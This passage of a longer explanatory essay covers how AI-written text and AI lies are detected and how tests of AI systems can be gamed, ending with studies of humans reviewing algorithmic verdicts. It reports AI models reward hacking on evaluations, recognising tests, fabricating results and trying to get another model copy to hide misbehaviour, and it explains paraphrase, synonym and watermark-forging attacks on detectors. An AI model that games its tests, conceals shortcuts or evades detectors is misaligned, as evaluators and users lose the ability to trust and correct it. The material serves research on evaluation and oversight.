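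Machines pass as human less easily in other formats. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, listeners took the most convincing system for a person 37.8% of the time. They recognised real speakers as human 86.7% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people correctly told real group discussions from ones written by language models 61% of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge.

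### A limit on every detector

If a machine wrote exactly as people do, no detector could recognise its text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, worked out how well a detector could do if machine and human writing were merely similar. They measure the difference by the *total variation distance*, or TV, which is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

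A detector divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it lets through. Its hit rate can therefore exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV, and the hit rate can't exceed 1. Plotting the highest possible hit rate for each false alarm rate gives a line that starts at TV, rises to 1 and then stays flat. The area under this line is the best possible AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

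If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A teacher who accepts false alarms on 1% of honest essays could then catch at most 21% of the AI-written ones. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the lowest possible error rate as (1 − TV)/2 when half of the texts are written by humans and half by AI. That is 40% here, so even the best detector would be right only 60% of the time.

The theorem doesn't give the size of TV in practice. A detector's measured results can provide a rough lower limit, because TV must be at least as large as the gap between the detector's actual hit rate and false alarm rate. Zaitsu and colleagues' classifier recognised all the AI comments and 99% of the human ones, which suggests a TV of at least about 0.99 for that kind of comment. The limit on AUC is then very close to 1 and rules out almost nothing. That limit starts to matter if models come to write more like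 people, or if an adversary trains one to imitate a particular group of writers.

### More text from the same source

Even a small difference between human and AI-generated text becomes detectable with enough samples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) addresses the bound by considering several independent samples together. If the two sources differ at all, the total variation distance between the collections approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

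A detector that flags 60% of a machine's texts and 40% of a person's is right 60% of the time about a single text. If someone submits 25 independent texts from the same source, the majority of its verdicts is right about 85% of the time. With 101 texts, this rises to about 98%. The number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of machine and human text, so halving that distance means detection takes about four times as many texts.

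This helps a website determine whether an account with hundreds of posts is a bot. It helps much less with a single essay. The sentences in an essay are not independent, and *Who Wrote This?* points out that the formula for the lowest error rate doesn't guarantee that errors vanish as texts get longer. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) adds that the reply assumes the detector knows how both sources write. A university doesn't know how each of its students writes, and a student may write some essays alone and others with AI.

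### What a few edits do

Russell and colleagues also ran automatic detectors on the articles their readers had judged. The table shows the share of AI articles each method caught, with 30 articles in each column.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pangram (commercial) | 100% | 100% | 90% |
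| GPTZero (commercial) | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 7% |

Across all 300 articles, Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of the human-written ones as AI-generated, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7%. The best commercial detector was therefore almost as good as the panel of readers, and much cheaper to use on thousands of texts.

The detectors Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars rely on how predictable a text is to a language model. Language models tend to choose likely words, so swapping some of these for less likely synonyms makes the text look more human. Shill and Nandi (2026) tested this in *Attacking Only Half the Data* with nine detectors, each set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. Binoculars caught 74% of AI texts before any changes, 68% after one round of paraphrasing and 30% after a program replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms.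 The AI texts came from older models, and the detectors did not include Pangram or GPTZero.

Suppose a university uses a detector that performs like this to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. If nobody disguises the AI text, it flags 74 AI essays and 9 human-written ones, so 11% of the accused students are innocent. If the cheats replace words with synonyms, it flags 30 AI essays and the same 9 human-written ones, so 23% of the accused are innocent. Each accusation is then less likely to be right, even though honest students are flagged no more often.

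A paraphraser trained to evade detectors can lower their hit rate more than an ordinary one. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 result by Ranganath and Ramesh, whose paraphraser cut the average hit rate to 0.1% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Edits can also make detectors flag honest writers' work as AI-generated. Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into human texts, and one of the simpler detectors flagged 98% of them, although it was set to flag only 1% of human texts. Users can avoid this by removing the characters before the check, which brought the rate back to 1%, but such cleaning can't undo synonym substitutions. Detectors can also misjudge short texts. RADAR, a trained classifier, flagged 61% of human texts of only 50 words. Shill and Nandi also cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which detectors wrongly flagged more than 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers.

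### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a hidden statistical pattern, or *watermark*. In a well-known method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the preceding word determines how the vocabulary is split, seemingly at random, into a green list and a red list. The model favours green words, and a detector that has the lists counts them.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the model picks green words 70% of the time. A 200-word text from the model then has about 140 green words, while a human text of the same length has about 100, with a standard deviation of 7. A person would almost never reach 140 by accident. Because the watermark deliberately creates this difference, detection no longer depends on the model having a recognisable style.

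Rewriting weakens the pattern. If a paraphrase keeps only a quarter of the original word pairs, those 50 pairs give about 35 green words and the other 150 give about 75, for a total of 110. Human text reaches that total about 9% of the time. The pattern would still be detectable in a longer text. With 2,000 words, the same paraphrase leaves about 1,100 green words, 4.5 standard deviations above the average for human text.

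Sadasivan and colleagues ran watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) through a paraphrasing program several times. The share of passages that the watermark detector caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, with false alarms held at 1%. Human raters judged that 77% of the rewritten passages preserved the content well. Another kind of detector searches a database of the model's past outputs, and the same attack reduced its accuracy from 100% to below 60%.

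An adversary can also forge a watermark. By querying the model many times, he can learn which words it favours, then write something offensive with the same pattern so that the model's developer gets the blame. Sadasivan and colleagues used small models and early watermarks, so newer schemes may be harder to remove, but an adversary can still avoid them by using a model that doesn't have a watermark.

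### When a language model lies

Even when readers know that a machine wrote a text, they may not know whether the machine is lying. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is not lying if it repeats the claim by reflex or has come to treat it as true. The researchers found little evidence that most earlier models built for lie-detection tests held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

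They tested four detectors. After the model makes a statement, one detector asks it 50 yes/no questions on unrelated subjects and records how likely the model is to answer yes or no to each. A classifier learns how these probabilities differ after truths and after lies.

Two other detectors, called *probes*, are classifiers that use the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. The Apollo probe is trained on simple factual statements to distinguish the activations of a model told to be honest from those of a model told to deceive. It then checks the activations behind each part of the model's answer. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activations from when the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it lied, so it can flag a model that answers no. The last detector is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole conversation,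 including the reasoning the model writes before answering.

In the first test, Cooney and colleagues used 31 models with openly available weights, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked the models trivia questions they could answer and told them either to be honest or to lie. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

For the second test, the researchers trained 13 versions of two related models to hide something. One kind of model assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. This is better evidence of a lie than a false answer alone, because the model uses the information it denies having. The table compares median balanced accuracy on prompted and trained lies.

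| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% |

Trained lies matter more than prompted ones because developers mainly want to catch a model that has picked up an aim in training and conceals it. Nobody will have told that model to lie, so a detector that only works when a model is instructed to lie would miss it.

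The three detectors failed for at least two reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions instead of training to make models hide the user's gender, the unrelated-questions detector and the Apollo probe still performed close to chance, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie in either case. But the Did-You-Lie probe reached 85%, so training probably weakened the signal it relies on.

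Some of the Apollo probe's drop in performance comes from its threshold. Its AUC on trained lies was still 0.75, so it usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but the researchers had set the threshold using ordinary requests, and it was in the wrong place for these lies. An auditor could choose a better threshold with labelled examples of the model's lies, but an auditor of a new model doesn't have them. Thresholds are also easy to set incorrectly. An earlier paper reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the hit rate fell to 73% after Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in its calibration code.

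The language model that read the reasoning scored highest on the trained lies, at 82%. But the researchers selected training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. It may do much worse on a model whose written reasoning looks innocuous.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other checks. The trained models were all of similar size, so nobody knows whether trained lies also become easier to detect in more capable models. Lies that emerge during ordinary training may look different from lies that researchers deliberately train into a model. The researchers also didn't train any model to evade the detectors, so even the 65% figure was not measured against adaptive adversaries.

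## Can an AI system game the test that measures it?

Lie detectors for language models try to establish whether a model believes what it writes. Most other tests of AI systems measure what a system can do or how it behaves. In either case, a system may score well without having the quality that the score is supposed to show. Economists have worked out a simple version of this problem in detail, in which a forecaster claims to know the chance of rain but may know nothing about it.

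### A test that an expert almost never fails

Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain. After a fixed number of days, a tester compares the forecasts with the weather and passes or fails him. The tester knows nothing about the weather in advance and does not want to reject a real expert. She therefore picks a test with at least a 99% chance of passing anyone who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, call a test "good" if it has this property and ends after a finite number of days.

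Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass any good test. If the expert's chance of failing is at most $\varepsilon$, the ignorant forecaster has a random method $\zeta$ for which

$$\Pr_{\zeta}\big(T(s,f)=\text{pass}\big)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every sequence of weather } s$$

Here $T$ is the test and $f$ is the series of forecasts the ignorant forecaster makes as the weather unfolds. His method depends on the test, so he has to know the test, but he doesn't need to know anything about the weather. He fails only if his own random draws are unlucky, whereas an expert fails only if the weather is freakish.

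The result is easy to see for a one-day test of rain forecasts. If the forecaster says 50%, a test that fails him when it rains would reject a true expert half the time, and so would a test that fails him when it stays dry. A good test therefore has to pass him either way, so he can always pass by saying 50%.

For longer tests, the proof treats the test as a zero-sum game in which the forecaster wins 1 from nature if he passes:

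1. Suppose nature has to move first and announce how it will choose the weather, including the odds of any random draws.
2. The forecaster can then calculate the true probability of rain each day and announce it.
3. A good test passes anyone who does this at least 99% of the time, so the forecaster can expect to win at least 0.99, whatever nature announces.
4. By the minimax theorem, he can expect just as much if he has to commit first. Some random method of forecasting must therefore pass 99% of the time against the worst possible weather.

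Randomising does not help Nature, because a random choice between two ways of producing weather is itself a way of producing weather, and the forecaster can announce the resulting probabilities too.

Suppose a calibration test runs for 10,000 days, allows forecasts in steps of ten percentage points and fails anyone whose calibration score is above 0.01. An expert who rounds the true probabilities to the nearest step is off by at most 0.05, which adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the score. Luck adds very little over so many days, so the expert almost always passes. An ignorant forecaster can therefore almost always pass as well.

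### Harder tests of the same kind

The tester could add more checks. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two wet ones. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. A tester who checked the days that follow two dry ones would catch him, because it always rains then. But in 2003 Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can, in the long run, satisfy all the checks of this type that a computer program could carry out.

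Under another natural test, the forecaster passes only if the weather that occurred was more likely under his forecasts than under some benchmark. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows that he can almost always pass without knowing anything about the weather. Over ten days, for example, there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. The forecaster copies the benchmark, picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability over the others. Every other sequence is then slightly more likely under his forecasts than under the benchmark, so he fails only if the sequence he ruled out occurs. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, whatever the weather.

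Keeping the test secret does not help much either. Foster and Vohra point out that picking at random from several good tests is itself a good test, so Sandroni's theorem still applies. But the forecaster needs to know which tests the tester might pick and how likely each one is.

### Ways out and what they cost

With unlimited data, the tester can do better. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that never ends and that no random method is sure to pass. The forecaster must submit a complete theory at the start, with a probability of rain after every possible history, including histories that never happen. Shmaya had shown that unlimited data is not enough if the tester sees only the forecasts for the days that occurred. One variant of the test can reject a forecaster after finitely many days, but Foster and Vohra warn that the wait can be extremely long.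 Olszewski and Sandroni prove only that, for any method an ignorant forecaster uses, there is weather that would expose him; they do not claim that he is likely to fail.

A more practical remedy is to restrict the theories a forecaster may announce. Suppose the tester knows that every day has the same chance of rain, independently of the others. She asks for that chance as a percentage and, after 1,000 days, passes anyone whose answer is within five percentage points of the actual share of wet days. An expert passes at least 99.8% of the time. A non-expert who picks a number between 0 and 100 at random passes at most 10% of the time, and no other method can guarantee him a noticeably higher pass rate.

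This works because it blocks the second step of the proof. If nature draws the chance of rain at random, the correct forecast is a mixture of many possible chances, but the forecaster may name only one. Pomatto proves that, in general, a restricted set of theories is testable exactly when some mixture of them is far enough from every theory in the set.

The tester, however, has to be right about the restriction. In the example, an expert who knows that rain is more likely in winter has no way to say so. Loosening the restriction can also bring the problem back. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) considers forecasters who may announce such mixtures too. An ignorant forecaster can then again pass any good test of finite length, and the tester needs unlimited data to stop him.

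Comparing several forecasters is often closer to what a decision-maker needs. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) ranks two forecasters by how likely each one's forecasts made the actual weather. Suppose rain follows a fair coin, one forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%. If it rains on five of ten days, the first forecaster's figures make that weather about 135 times as likely as the second's. On a scale where the two scores add up to 1, the first forecaster scores 0.993, although his forecasts are also wrong. The comparison identifies the better forecaster but doesn't show whether either is good. Foster and Vohra also describe a result by Olszewski and Sandroni in which several ignorant forecasters, without coordinating, all pass a test meant to pick out one who knows the truth.

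The last way to prevent gaming relies on the forecaster's limited computing power. Sandroni's theorem proves that a successful method exists, but carrying it out may take too long. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that is quick to run but that a forecaster who doesn't know the weather can pass only by factoring large numbers. The test treats the sequence of wet and dry days as a large number followed by a list of its factors, and forecasters fail if they did not give correct lists a high probability when they occurred. Most computer scientists believe no ordinary computer can factor large numbers quickly, but nobody has proved this. The protection also weakens as the forecaster's computing power grows relative to the tester's.

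### What carries over to AI systems

Sandroni's theorem does not cover most tests of AI ability. The tester in the theorem knows nothing about the weather, but someone who sets a mathematics problem or a programming task usually knows the answer or has a program that can check it. A system that cannot do mathematics will not pass a mathematics exam by drawing answers at random. The theorem also applies only to tests that an expert almost never fails, so it does not cover a tester who can tolerate failing some competent systems.

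Gaming the test is more of a concern when an AI system forecasts real events and the tester judges it on calibration alone. A good record is then weak evidence of knowledge, and comparing the system with other forecasters on the same questions would be more informative. The tester should also choose the questions. Drucker describes a method that watches a sequence of wet and dry days and eventually predicts the share of wet days in a period that follows. If the method can choose both when to predict and how many days the prediction covers, it is very likely to be accurate for any sequence.

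The forecaster in the theorem knows the test, and AI systems often have some information about theirs. Public test questions can end up in a system's training data, and a system that can run programs may be able to inspect the computer that hosts the test. A system that can affect its own score directly is in a stronger position than the forecaster, who has no influence over the weather or the verdict, and it doesn't need a random method to pass.

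If a test only records what a system does during the test, a system that recognises the test and behaves well until it ends will produce the same record as one that always behaves well.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

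METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the expected answer that the task was meant to hide. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The model's result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

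| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It cheats on four, solves three honestly and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those attempts out and 70% if cheating counts as success. Since the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, the same ten attempts can put the model's time horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks. Leaving out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

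Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may underestimate a model that could have. Any cheating that METR missed would raise the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

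METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How often it happens

METR did not give a cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had published rates for an older model, OpenAI's o3, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). That model gamed the score in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed probably because the model could see the whole scoring program in the first set. The rate therefore depends as much on the test as on the model. METR also notes in its 2026 report that instructions and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

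Developers have reported similar behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that in coding work GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did so. The trade publication R&D World quotes the card as describing cases in which the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

Some models also recognise tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model wrote that it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated examination of its behaviour. The true rate may be higher, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the evaluation it was in.

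### A badly specified score or an intent to deceive

Many researchers would call most of these cases failures of specification. Developers train models by rewarding whatever a scoring program accepts. If a shortcut earns the reward, training makes the model more likely to take it, even if the model has no intent to deceive. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and the obvious remedy is to write a better scoring program. The large difference between o3's two rates fits this explanation well.

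This explanation fits other evidence less well. METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task explicitly rules out. In its 2025 report, METR found that models disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so they could evidently tell that users would object. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A loophole in a score explains why a model takes a shortcut, but not why it would hide the shortcut. The reason for hiding it could still be innocent, for example if training penalised models that admitted to shortcuts and so rewarded silence.

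Experiments could help to separate misunderstanding from deception. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 20% of attempts. If a clear ban reduces this to 1%, the original instructions were probably at fault. If the rate only falls to 18%, misunderstanding is a poor explanation, though the model may be following a strong habit without any plan to mislead. The tester can then check whether the model reports its shortcuts. A model that reports them is breaking the rules without deceiving anyone. If the model leaves them out, and does so more often when it has evidence that nobody will check, the case for deception is much stronger.

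When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to the suspicion of being tested, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. This suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. It does not prove an intent to deceive, because a model may treat an obviously artificial situation differently for harmless reasons, and suppressing internal signals can have side effects.

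A model's written reasoning can be the most direct evidence, if developers have not trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent. METR praises OpenAI for avoiding such training and is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. If the model's cheating and concealment were easy to detect, OpenAI would probably have noticed more dangerous tendencies too. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have become better behaved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an evaluator could not tell which from an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

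## Does human review make an algorithm harder to fool?

Having a person check an algorithm's decisions is an obvious defence against people who fool it. People and algorithms often make different mistakes, so a reviewer might catch the algorithm's. For example, when Kleinberg and colleagues had a language model rewrite stories to fool a classifier, the new versions were no harder for people to judge than the originals.

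Whether she does more good than harm depends on which decisions she changes. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 statements into truths and lies and gets 800 right. An ideal reviewer spots 100 of the 200 mistakes, corrects them and leaves everything else alone, which raises the total to 900. Another reviewer overrides 200 verdicts at random. About 160 of those were right and 40 were wrong, so the total falls to 680. In general, if the program's accuracy is $a$, the reviewer overrides a share $o$ of its verdicts and a share $q$ of her overrides are correct, the final accuracy is

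$$a + o\,(2q - 1)$$

A reviewer helps only if more than half of her overrides are correct, which gets harder as the program improves. If the program is 90% accurate, a random override is correct only 10% of the time. To help, she has to pick out cases where the program fails more than five times as often as usual.

### People checking a lie detector

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do with a real classifier that detects lies better than they do. First, 986 people each wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. They earned £2 if a later participant believed the lie. The researchers discarded unusable answers and used the remaining 1,536 statements to train and test the classifier. It was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but wrongly flagged 47%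 of the true statements.

Another 2,040 people then acted as judges. Each read one statement and decided whether to accuse the writer of lying. Judges earned 50p for a correct answer, and they knew that half of all the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 510:

1. Judges in the first group had no classifier.
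2. Judges in the second group always saw its verdict.
3. Judges in the third group could buy the verdict for 5p.
4. Judges in the fourth group had the same offer, but those who accepted it got their money back instead of a verdict.

The fourth group allowed a check on whether people who ask for a verdict are more suspicious to begin with. The table shows how often judges in each group accused liars and honest writers, as calculated from the reported accuracy and accusation rates.

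| | Lies accused | Truths accused | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No classifier | 15.7% | 22.7% | 46.5% |
| Verdict always shown | 36.9% | 23.9% | 56.5% |
| Verdict for sale | 32.5% | 31.0% | 50.8% |
| Verdict requested but withheld | 21.6% | 24.7% | 48.4% |
| Classifier alone | 80.8% | 47.1% | 66.9% |

Without a classifier, judges accused only 19% of writers of lying, although they knew half the statements were lies. Judges who always saw the classifier's verdict were more accurate than unaided judges but less accurate than the classifier alone.

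The judges made only half as many false accusations as the classifier, but they also accused fewer than half as many liars. Randomly discarding half of the classifier's accusations would leave about 40% of liars and 24% of honest writers accused. The judges did no better, so there is little sign that they could tell the classifier's correct accusations from its false ones.

In the group that could buy the classifier's verdict, 31% bought it. When the classifier labeled a statement a lie, 85% of these buyers accused the writer, compared with 40% of the judges who saw the verdict without asking. The buyers do not seem to have been unusually suspicious. In the fourth group, judges who asked for a verdict and did not get one accused 28% of writers, while those who did not ask accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

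Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the judges who always saw the verdict were of two types. About 30% followed it, as the buyers did, and the rest ignored it, accusing about 20% of writers whatever the verdict. This mix would accuse about 40% of writers after a "lie" verdict and 15% after a "truth" verdict, close to the actual rates of 40% and 13%. If this is right, hardly anyone was reviewing the classifier in the useful sense of deciding which verdicts to trust.

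### Resistance to confident accusations

A reviewer might do better if she knew the program's accuracy and its confidence in each verdict. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave people both pieces of information in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. The 373 participants each judged ten written statements about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. An imaginary AI system rated each statement from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and the participants used the same scale. Some worked with a system that was 89% accurate and others with one that was 54% accurate.

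The better system had an AUC of 0.90 by itself, but the participants who reviewed its verdicts reached only 0.76. With the weaker system, the AUC was 0.54 for the system and 0.57 for the participants, a gain small enough to be luck. (PsyPost reported these figures as percentages of correct answers, but they measure how well the answers rank true statements above false ones.)

Participants changed the system's accusations much more than its favourable verdicts. They moved the score by an average of 19 points towards "true" when the system judged a statement to be a lie, and by 5 points towards "lie" when it judged a statement to be true. They made the largest changes to the most confident verdicts, especially accusations.

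Some of this comes from the scale, because someone who ignored the system and always answered 0 would differ by 5 points from a hesitant verdict and by 45 from a confident one. However, the changes grew with confidence only for accusations, which the scale cannot explain. Nor does the scale explain the drop in AUC, because moving every score towards the middle by the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged.

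Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. People overestimate their ability to detect lies, and those who thought they were better than the system changed its scores more (a correlation of 0.34). They may also hesitate to call someone a liar without a strong reason.

The participants earned nothing extra for being right, so they may have taken less care than a real investigator would. The system's confidence was also random, so its high-confidence verdicts were no more reliable than its low-confidence ones. A good real detector is right more often when its confidence is high, so resisting those verdicts would do more damage.

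An earlier experiment with a real classifier had a similar result. Kleinberg and Verschuere found in 2021 that the classifier was 69% accurate on its own, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

### Seeing the verdict first

Advice from a program can improve human judgment if people receive it early enough. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. At the end of each show, two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both choose "split", they share the prize, which averaged more than £13,000. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

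The researchers trained a program on the contestants' facial expressions, words and voices, along with their age and sex and the size of the prize. It correctly predicted 65.6% of decisions in clips left out of its training. In a first experiment, 615 people who watched the clips were right 53.5% of the time.

In a second experiment, 597 people each watched the same 20 clips. Some received no help. For the others, the program flagged four clips as very likely to end in "steal" or very likely to end in "split", and three of the four flags were correct. One group saw each flag before the clip and another saw it afterwards. The table shows how often people were right.

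| Clips | No flags | Flag before clip | Flag after clip |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged "steal" | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Flagged "split" | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Not flagged | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| All 20 | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

Flags shown before the clip clearly helped, but the overall gain of 4.8 percentage points exaggerates the effect. About half of that gain comes from clips without flags, where the group that saw flags first was probably just luckier. On flagged clips, which are better evidence, people who saw the flag first were right about 64% of the time, compared with about 52% for people who weren't shown flags. Someone who followed every flag would have been right 75% of the time.

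The two groups that saw flags had the same information, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. People who see a "steal" flag first watch the clip for signs of dishonesty, while people who have already formed an opinion compare the flag with that opinion and often discount it. Of those who saw the flags first, 71% said they had relied on them at least partly, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards.

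These people became more accurate by relying more on the program, but the experiment provides no evidence that they got better at spotting its mistakes. If an adversary has fooled the program, a reviewer who sees its verdict first may look for reasons to agree with the wrong answer.

### Too little trust and too much

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm that would improve one's decisions, and it leads reviewers to overrule the algorithm when it is right. The opposite problem is *automation bias*, which leads them to accept errors that a careful check would have caught.

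Serra-Garcia and Gneezy review 13 studies of algorithmic advice, including several from medicine and law. In nine of them, people received the advice before forming an opinion, and in all nine it affected what they did. In one of the nine, Dijkstra's 1999 study of legal advice, 79% of participants agreed with a computer system whose opinion was wrong. In another, radiologists' assessments moved 16–18% closer to an AI system's when they could see it.

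In the other four studies, people had already formed an opinion, and the advice had little effect. In one, Stevenson and Doleac studied American judges, who already know the case when they receive a score for the offender's risk of committing another crime. The judges changed some sentences in response, but the scores had no detectable effect on overall imprisonment or public safety. Timing might explain this pattern, but the studies also differ in their people, tasks and stakes, so the comparison is only suggestive. The game-show experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the timing and little else.

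Experts can also accept a machine's mistakes while claiming to distrust it. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, describes a study where experts accepted wrongly harsh decisions more often if they believed an AI system had made them rather than a person. With lie detectors, people instead resisted the harsh verdicts most, which may be because calling someone a liar feels more serious than giving a low mark. An organisation cannot assume that its reviewers will be too lenient or too harsh without testing them on the task in question.

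### When a person and a program do better together

Lie detection is a hard test for human review because people are so bad at it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on a wide range of tasks. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

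*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis with newer studies and estimates a loss of 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). AI agents found the studies, extracted the data and calculated the results with minimal human involvement. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the larger figure is weak evidence that combinations have become worse, but the new analysis gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

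Expecting people working with an algorithm to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard. In the lie detection experiment with a real classifier, people who always saw its verdict were less accurate than the classifier but more accurate than unaided people. An organisation that will not let a program decide alone, for legal or other reasons, may care more about the improvement over unaided people.

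Vaccaro and colleagues also found that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This makes sense if people find it hard to know when to defer. Suppose a program is 80% accurate and a reviewer is 54% accurate, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about whether a statement is a lie, the program is right 77% of the time, so the reviewer should defer to it unless she has a specific reason not to. If the reviewer is 90% accurate, she is right in 69% of disagreements, so she can usually trust her own judgment and use the program for cases she finds difficult.

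A reviewer who is less accurate than the program overall can still help if she has information it lacks and knows when to use it. Suppose an insurer's program judges 80% of claims correctly, and in one claim out of ten the reviewer can settle the question by phoning a garage. If she overrides the program only after such a call, accuracy rises to 82%. If she also decides all the other claims on her own impression, which is right 54% of the time, accuracy falls to about 59%.

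This suggests that reviewers should see different evidence than the program does. None of the judges in the lie detection experiments could ask questions or check facts, so the results provide little evidence about an investigator who can.

### Attacks on the reviewer's trust

An adversary can also undermine the user's trust in the program. If a program is 90% accurate and its user is 54% accurate without it, persuading her to ignore it can lower accuracy to 54%. The adversary only has to make the program fail often enough for her to lose confidence in it, and after that he no longer needs to fool it.

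In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues at Purdue University tested which mistakes damage trust the most. Their 225 participants identified birds in photographs with help from an image classifier that was 96% accurate on unaltered pictures. For each photograph, a participant chose one of nine kinds of bird, saw the classifier's answer and then gave a final answer.

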